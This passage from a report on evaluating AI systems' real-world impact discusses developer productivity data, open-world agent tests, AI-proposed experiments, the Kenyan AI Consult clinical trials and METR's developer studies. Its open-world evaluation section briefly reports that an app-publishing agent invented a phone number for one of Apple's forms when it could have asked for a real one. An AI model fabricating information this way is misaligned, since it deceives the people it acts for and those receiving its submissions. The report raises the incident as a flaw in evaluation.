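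| What developers produced | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator could use these figures to report that AI multiplied output by 17 or raised it by 30%, depending on the row. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. In its simplest form, with equal weights, the output of a stage is

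Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the material from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent follows from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. If AI doubles X and people work no harder, Y rises by 21%. If AI makes X unlimited, Y rises by 26% and no further. After several such stages, a huge increase in code becomes a modest increase in finished software.

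To measure use, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. The researchers estimated total use of new applications in their first three months from ratings or downloads, and it did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new applications failed to find even a modest audience. Either the extra applications are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data do not show which. These figures track a whole market over time with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of AI than the figures for individual developers. They also omit software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

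### Open-world evaluations

The studies by He and Demirer measure what happens when many people use AI tools. To find out what a system can do almost alone, some researchers give it one long task in a realistic setting, often with real services or customers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). People may help with obstacles that are not part of the test, and the researchers study the record of the system's actions instead of relying on a single score.

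For their first such test, the researchers asked an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Publication was the measure of success. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, posted a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had given it.

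The agent succeeded by the chosen measure, but the published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved it anyway. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms when it could have asked for a real one. An evaluator who recorded only whether the app was published would have missed these problems. Kapoor and colleagues don't report whether anyone found the app useful.

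Open-world evaluations usually consist of one attempt, so they can show that something is possible but not how often it would work. Kapoor and colleagues say such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ from each other. People can also disagree about how much a success means. A researcher at Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer, at a cost of about $20,000. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would have produced and were unimpressed. The compiler worked, but reliability and ease of maintenance need to be measured separately.

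### Experiments: how many tried, and who repeated them

For a system that proposes scientific ideas, the easiest result to record is that scientists find a proposal promising. Harder results are, in order, a positive result in one laboratory, the same result in an independent laboratory, and a use, such as a drug that helps patients. A positive laboratory result is much better evidence than a scientist's approval, but only if the report also gives the number of attempts. If a laboratory tests 100 worthless proposals and each has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, about five will appear to work.

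In 2025, a Stanford laboratory tested ideas for treating liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) from Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that generate research hypotheses. The laboratory tried drugs aimed at three kinds of target the system had suggested, and drugs for two of the three reduced signs of scarring in small samples of lab-grown human liver tissue. Two out of three is impressive for drug research, but three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and many drugs that work on tissue fail in patients.

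OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger test in February 2026. The language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, a robotic laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the companies reported that the best one made the protein for about 40% less than the previous record. The model therefore found the improvement through a long search and did not predict it from the start. This is useful if robots can run thousands of tests cheaply, but it is a different ability from proposing three ideas of which two work. The companies tested only one protein in one production system, so the gain may not carry over to others.

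Both of these reports describe work by one laboratory or partnership, and neither includes a repeat by an unconnected laboratory. Repetition matters partly because scientists can misread a successful experiment. In 2023, researchers in California reported that an AI-guided robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It identified each product from its X-ray pattern. Other chemists re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had made no new materials, because software had misidentified most of the products and the rest were already known. Both sides accepted that the robots had made something but disagreed about whether it matched the target, and settling that took expert judgment.

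Experts also choose which ideas to test. If scientists pick the three most plausible suggestions from a list of fifty, the success rate depends on their choices as well as the system's suggestions. It also leaves out any correct idea that the scientists thought absurd, which is where a superhuman system would differ most from them. A laboratory could reserve some tests for ideas that its scientists rank low. If those succeed as often as the ones they rank high, the scientists' selection does not improve the success rate.

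Even the official outcome of a drug trial can reflect something other than whether the drug works. Companies often stop early trials for business reasons. Kaul and Khurshid examined datasets of past trials used to test whether AI can predict trial outcomes. One, TrialBench, records a negative outcome if a trial did not recruit enough patients. Another, CTO, infers missing outcomes from the company's share price. A system could score well on these datasets by identifying badly run trials, without being able to tell which drugs work.

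### Profits: after costs, over time, and for whom

Profit seems measurable without experts judging the system's decisions, because it depends on what customers pay. It also depends on which costs the evaluator subtracts and when they stop counting. Evaluators have started to use profit as a measure, as when Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and money.

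Suppose a lender lets an AI system choose the borrowers for 1,000 three-year loans of £1,000 each. Borrowers pay 12% interest a year and repay the £1,000 at the end of the third year. The lender pays 5% a year for the money it lends, and £30,000 a year for the system and the staff who supervise it. In the second year, 80 borrowers stop paying and never repay the £1,000.

| What the lender counts | Result |
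|---|---|
| Interest received in the first year | £120,000 |
| The same, after the cost of the money | £70,000 |
| The same, after the system and staff | £40,000 |
| Total for two years, after the 80 defaults | −£9,600 |

A company advertising the system could truthfully quote any of the first three figures. Running costs can also be large. In Kapoor and colleagues' App Store test, writing and submitting the app cost about $25, but having the agent check for Apple's decision over ten days cost about $975. Leaving out the cost of checking would make a business that sold such apps look far more profitable than it was.

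The period matters because some decisions bring in money early and lose it later. The lender's £40,000 profit at the end of the first year is calculated as if every loan will be repaid. A careful accountant would subtract an estimate of future defaults, but that estimate is an expert's forecast. The profit therefore doesn't depend on expert judgment only once the last loan has closed.

Two systems with the same profit may also have taken very different risks. One might lend to people in many trades and towns, while the other lends mostly to workers at one factory. Their accounts look the same until the factory closes. An evaluator can estimate the difference beforehand by working out how much each system would lose in a bad year. A short run of good results isn't enough to make that estimate, and in trading it takes a long record to separate skill from luck.

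Someone else may also bear the loss. If the lender sells the loans to an investor at full price after the first year, it keeps the £40,000, and the defaults appear in the investor's accounts. Profit also measures the owner's gain, which may come partly at other people's expense. In the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, new applications multiplied while total use did not, so a developer whose new application does well may mostly be taking users from other developers. That is still success for a company, but total use is closer to the right measure for a government that wants to know whether AI makes people better off.

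### Expert opinion inside a result

Merging a pull request is often a reviewer's decision, so an evaluator who counts merges to avoid expert judgment still relies on it. Careful reviewers may reject a good solution that they don't understand, so the merge rate, like any expert rating, is limited by what the reviewers can understand. If reviewers don't read the code carefully, they accept bad code too, and the merge rate is a poor measure of quality.

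Several studies suggest that reviewers are reading less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load about doubled, automated reviewers came to cover more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. AI-assisted contributions from people with little previous involvement in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

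*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations with AI projects. The number of human review comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request, including those without detectable AI use. The rate of human review was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The difference may therefore come from who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

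This makes a merge in 2026 weaker evidence of quality than a merge in 2024, so comparing the two years will overstate the improvement in AI even if nobody is trying to cheat. Evaluators can partly correct for this by having reviewers examine a random sample of merged changes from both years with equal care, and by tracking later results for those changes, such as faults that users report. The review still depends on expert judgment, but it applies the same standard to both years.

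Some results depend more on human judgment than others. Pathologists use judgment to identify a cancer, but they examine the tissue itself and usually agree. Apple's reviewers decide whether an application follows the store's rules, which has little to do with whether it is any good. An evaluator can assess how much a result depends on judgment by asking who could have changed the record without anything else in the world changing. Hardly anyone could do that for a death, but a single colleague could do it for a code merge by deciding differently.

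### Questions to answer before collecting data

An evaluator who waits for the data before choosing a measure can pick whichever one looks best. Medical researchers guard against this by publishing their plans, and MASAI's researchers registered their trial and fixed its main result and its 20% margin in the protocol. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a similar discipline for AI systems generally. They would have evaluators name the people affected and their goals, choose indicators that fit those goals, explain how the system should change them, and only then measure over time. Evaluators of any system could write down answers to these questions first:

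1. Who is supposed to benefit, and what do they want? For an AI coding assistant, Mondal and Bhardwaj separate senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the software. A gain for one group can be a loss for another.
2. Which step will the evaluation record, and what lies between it and the goal? If the step is "merged" and the goal is software that people use, the plan should say so.
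3. Who decides that the result has happened? If a person does, the plan should say whether they know that AI was involved, and what happens to a correct answer that they don't understand.
4. What is the comparator? Mondal and Bhardwaj distinguish a person's performance before they ever used the system from their performance without it at the same date. A student may do better with an AI tutor open on the screen and worse than before once it is closed.
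5. How will the evaluators count attempts that failed, stopped early or never got a test?
6. When does the counting stop, and what will happen to harm that appears later?
7. How large a difference would count as success, and how large a deterioration would be unacceptable?
8. Which costs will the evaluators subtract, and who pays if the system fails?
9. Which version of the system is on trial, and when may people step in to help it? Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and its reason, and publishing the logs so that outsiders can check them.
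10. If two results point in opposite directions, which one decides? A hospital might find more cancers and also send more healthy women for surgery. Mondal and Bhardwaj prefer to report such results separately, because a single combined score depends on weights that somebody has to choose. If a decision needs one number, the evaluators should set the weights while they still don't know which system they would favour.

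## One clinical tool scored both ways: expert ratings and patient results in Kenya

Researchers have used both expert ratings and patient results to score AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It is used at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Physicians who read the notes thought that clinicians with the tool gave better care, but a later trial that counted failed treatments showed no clear difference. AI Consult isn't superhuman. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and it advised clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and an internship. But few other tools have both kinds of score from the same clinics.

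### How the alerts work

A clinical officer types notes into an electronic record. Whenever the officer leaves one of five sections (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the model everything typed so far, without the patient's name. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

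A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell is one the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they may then leave the record unchanged. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia but whose clinician had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the abnormal result, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

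Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of the tool, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The newer version checks every visit, but it still has only the information the clinician has typed.

### What physicians saw in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 of Penda's clinics from the end of January to mid-April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the study's table lists 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the first figure as 20,859, so the reported total probably comes from two swapped digits. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the ratings come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

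The raters were 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment in each set of notes from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

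These raters were strict. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction in treatment errors, this implies that the raters found such errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of the patients never answered. Even so, most patients whose treatment the raters would have criticised probably improved.

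Patients' behaviour was no better as a measure. Patients given medicines that a physician rated inappropriate were less likely to seek care outside Penda afterwards (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

The study's main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician listens to a child's chest but doesn't record it, a reminder to write it down would improve the rating without changing the child's care. The raters also often disagreed: when two physicians read the same notes, their agreement on whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement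 tends to hide differences between groups, so it probably didn't cause the difference in ratings, but a shared preference for fuller notes could have.

The comparison tested coaching as well as the software. From March, Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed near 40% among the other clinicians, for whom the tool ran with its alerts hidden. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% before March and 13% afterwards. Some of that improvement may come from the coaching, and some from software repairs Penda made in February.

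OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, chose the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and most of the others worked for Penda. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far these interests could have shaped the scores. But Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes, and the models' grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model, because one checked their work all day.

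The study is therefore good evidence that a tool combined with coaching produces notes in which physicians find fewer errors. It provides much less evidence about patients' health.

### A trial that counted failed treatments

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested how a version of the same tool affected patient results. PATH, the global health non-profit that sponsored the trial, published the plan in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) before the first patient enrolled. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across the 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who used the tool for one patient would apply what they learned to the next. The Gates Foundation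 funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice on the tool but had no role in the study. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

The analysis covered 9,347 patients the officers saw between April and July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it almost a year later. The main outcome measured was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with about 1% of them.

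Experts still decided what counted as a failure. Two members of a panel of six family physicians reviewed a summary of each reported event, without knowing the officer's group, and judged whether it met the definition and was related to the original illness. A third settled any disagreement. Some of these decisions, such as whether a prescription was inappropriate, resemble the verdicts of Korom's raters. But the panel judged events reported after the visit, so an error that had no consequences was unlikely to count.

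The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits and, like Korom's raters, preferred those written with the tool. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The ratios for the diagnosis and for the completeness of the notes were almost the same.

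The results for treatment failure were less clear. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. For events this rare, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks, so the best estimate was that the tool cut failures by about 23%, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

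### Why the two comparisons point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their statistical model and table of clinics suggest it may have arisen because the two groups drew their patients from a different mix of clinics. The clinic in Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 8.6% of those seen without it, while the one in Pipeline supplied 1.9% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where officers with the tool saw more of their patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

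In an invented example of this effect, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic where failure is more common.

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
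| Both together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

To correct for this, the trial's model gives every clinic its own underlying failure rate, so it relies mostly on comparisons between patients at the same clinic. It also gives every officer their own rate. If one officer with the tool had many failures, the raw total includes them all, but the model attributes part of the excess to that officer. With only 196 failures among 103 officers, a few officers could noticeably change the totals.

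The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate. Adding the patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience moved it only to 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. But outsiders can't fully check the explanation, because the paper gives the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is less persuasive than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

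The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw figures of 2.2% and 2.0%, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, gives a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Both are accurate, but neither mentions that the other comparison points in the opposite direction, so someone who sees only one can easily get the wrong impression.

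### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with the tool nearly halving treatment failures or making them slightly more common. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which lies just outside the interval. Their abstract states that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is too strong a conclusion from these results. The trial did not establish a reduction, and its results make a very large one unlikely.

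A small benefit would still matter. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer a year if all its patients resembled those in the trial. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so at that rate each failure prevented would cost about $8 in model fees. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

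Seventeen patients died or went to hospital in the group without the tool, compared with 14 in the group with it. The reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. The abstract describes the tool as safe, but the paper includes a warning that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harm.

### Advice that officers did not follow

A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

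Like MASAI, the trial therefore tested people using the tool, not the tool alone, and a clinic needs that result when deciding whether to install it. If the advice was as good as the panel thought, officers who followed all of it might have had fewer failures. We can't tell from the trial whether they did. Comparing patients whose officers followed the advice with patients whose officers didn't would be confounded if officers accept advice more readily for certain kinds of patient.

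The officers may also have been right more often than the panel believed, because they had examined the patient and the panel had not.

### Better notes and better health

A Nigerian study gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers who read notes later can judge whether a record is consistent but can't know what the clinician missed or left out. At two clinics in Kano, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

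Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests, which depend much less on opinion, gave mixed results. The model's feedback led workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that did come back negative. They didn't detect a significantly greater share of these illnesses. The Nigerian workers had a different tool and less medical training than physicians, and many of their patients would normally have gone to a physician, so we can't tell from this study what happened in Kenya. But it shows that reviewers can prefer a plan that isn't noticeably better for the patient.

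Some of the Kenyan trial's more specific measures also did not match the expert ratings. Among patients with a fever, 46% were treated correctly with respect to antibiotics without the tool and 42% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correct treatment included giving no antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost to run.

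Even a real improvement in care might barely change the failure rate. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up without much help. Better decisions about a cold or a sore throat make little measurable difference two weeks later.

Other benefits may take longer to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether another officer would have noticed the problem without the alert. But if Njeri had sent the boy home, a phone call 14 days later might have recorded that his cold was gone and missed the heart defect.

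## Separating the system's effect from everything else

In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinical officers had the AI tool. To judge whether the tool helped, we have to compare that rate with how often treatment would have failed for the same patients if their officers had worked without it, which nobody can observe.

### The missing comparison

Let Y(1) be a patient's result if the clinician uses the system, and Y(0) the same patient's result if the clinician doesn't. The system's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Each patient gets only one of the two, so an evaluator never sees the difference for anybody. But it is possible to estimate the average effect over many patients:

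τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E means the average over everyone the study is about. The tempting shortcut is to subtract the average result of people who happened not to get the system (T = 0) from the average result of people who did (T = 1). That difference has two parts:

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0])

The term in round brackets measures the confounding, which is how far apart the two groups would have been if nobody had used the system.

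Suppose a hospital uses an AI scan reader only for smokers. Without it, 12 in every 1,000 smokers and 4 in every 1,000 other patients would die of lung cancer. With it, 9 in every 1,000 smokers die. The hospital's records then show 9 deaths per 1,000 patients with the AI and 4 without, so the AI appears to cause 5 extra deaths per 1,000 when it actually prevents 3. In the formula, the effect on smokers is −3 and the bracket is 12 − 4 = 8, which add up to 5.

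Random assignment removes the bracketed term. If a coin toss decides who gets the system, the toss is unrelated to smoking, age or anything else about the patients, so on average the two groups would have done equally well without the system. The difference between their results then estimates τ. The groups can still differ by chance, which is a reason to run larger studies. Nobody has to list the possible confounders or understand why the system works, so random assignment is especially useful for evaluating a system that is more capable than the experts.

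The formula doesn't fix what "without the system" means. The same system will have a different average effect against each comparator.

### Tasks, people or clinics

An evaluator also has to decide what to randomize, such as people or tasks. *Contamination* occurs when the system affects results in the group that is supposed to do without it. If tasks are randomized, a developer may learn a trick from an AI tool on Monday and use it on Tuesday's task, for which the tool isn't allowed. Contamination usually makes the groups more alike, so the study understates the system's effect.

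| What the coin toss assigns | What it handles well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or patients | Compares each person with themselves | People carry lessons from one task to the next |
| People | Keeps those lessons inside one group | Colleagues in different groups talk and share work |
| Clinics, teams or companies | Puts colleagues in the same group | There are few units, and they may differ a lot |

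The Kenyan researchers chose people, although officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could still have talked.

Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose two app developers have 100 users each, and a coin toss gives one of them an AI tool. That developer makes a better app and takes 20 users from the other. The trial shows a gap of 40 users, 120 against 80, but the total is still 200. An evaluator who cares about total use would have to randomly assign whole markets, and there are rarely enough markets to do that.

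### METR's developer trials

Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Tasks differ greatly in size, so METR didn't simply compare hours. Developers estimated before the draw how long each task would take without AI. According to TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, METR appears to fit an equation of this form:

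log(time taken) = a + b · log(estimated time) + τ · AI

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the percentage change in time is e^τ − 1. The developers made their estimates before random assignment, so the estimates can differ between the groups only by chance. Including the estimates removes much of the variation that comes from the tasks.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of both.

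| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and bases this mostly on what participants said in conversation. It calls the new data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

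Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Assignment was still random for the tasks that developers submitted, but the missing tasks were disproportionately those where AI helps most.

One developer admitted to withholding tasks from the trial if AI could finish them in 2 hours and they would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 22%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, and adding more developers who do the same won't correct it. This is why METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

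METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part or submitting some tasks. Among the submitted tasks, developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were mostly slow ones, the remaining ones would make unaided work look faster than it is. Some developers also said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took equally long may not have been done equally well. Others had trouble saying how long a task took, because they did other work while an AI agent handled it.

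TFD tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. Its estimate of the speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% for the rest, and about 25% for the developer who gained the most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, which gave a speed-up of roughly 20%. TFD describes this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large speed-ups. But it can't account for a task that goes from 20 hours to 2, because its estimates for the missing tasks are based on tasks that developers were willing to submit.

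METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none, instead of assigning task by task. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR also considered running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same task.

### What METR has found since

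METR has since piloted the same-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

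This design lets everyone use AI, assigns the task, and times how fast the script runs. But it uses an older model for comparison, so the 1.8 doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. The 1.8 also comes from a single task, which may suit one model better than the other.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the problem of reluctant participants, but respondents have to guess Y(0), the result they would have had without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported finishing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The two gains can differ because AI makes some low-value jobs quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might build an interactive data display that would once have taken days, even though the project barely needs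 it.

METR doubts that the gains reported in its survey are as large as people said. In the early-2025 trial, developers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. In the survey, METR examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR also expects that trials with an unaided group may become more expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing. A superhuman system would make this problem worse, since there might be no unaided group able to finish some tasks.

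METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its largest recent attempt to isolate AI's effect, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study had no random assignment; there is only one Anthropic, so METR compared the company's recent pace of improvement with its earlier pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

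That ratio depends heavily on the choice of comparison. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), which would make almost any later period look like an acceleration.

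METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The 80% is an expert judgment about what would have happened without AI, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, it's probably better evidence than Anthropic's informal polls, in which staff put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain in speed doesn't carry over to the whole company.

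### Results that nobody recorded

Often an evaluator can't run an experiment and has only records of people's past decisions. If those decisions determined which results were recorded, the evaluator faces the *selective labels* problem. In bail cases, for example, courts learn whether a released defendant fails to return, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned if released.

In an invented case, doctors read the scans of 1,000 patients and send 30 for a biopsy, which finds cancer in 12. An AI system reads the same scans and flags 40 patients. Twenty of them are among the 30 that the doctors sent, and 11 of those have cancer. The doctors had cleared the other 20 flagged patients, so nobody follows them up.

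According to the hospital's records, the doctors missed no cancers, because a cancer enters the records only if a doctor ordered the biopsy. By the same records, the system missed one cancer and raised 29 false alarms, nine for patients whose biopsies found no cancer and 20 for patients whom nobody followed up. But the true score depends on how many of those 20 patients have cancer. For simplicity, we assume that everyone whom both the doctors and the system cleared is healthy.

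| Cancers among the 20 | System's flags that are correct | Cancers the system finds | Cancers the doctors find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 40 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 5 | 16 of 40 | 16 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| 10 | 21 of 40 | 21 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

The hospital's records are the same in every row, so counting the untested patients as healthy means choosing the top row. Leaving them out isn't neutral either. The system then has 11 correct flags out of 20 and the doctors have 12 out of 30, but the doctors agreed with all 20 of the system's remaining flags, and those are probably the easier cases.

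The hospital could call the 20 patients back for another scan. If there were 20,000 of them, it could call back a random 2,000 and multiply the number of cancers found by ten to estimate the total. It should also call back some patients whom both the doctors and the system cleared, since both may have missed a cancer.

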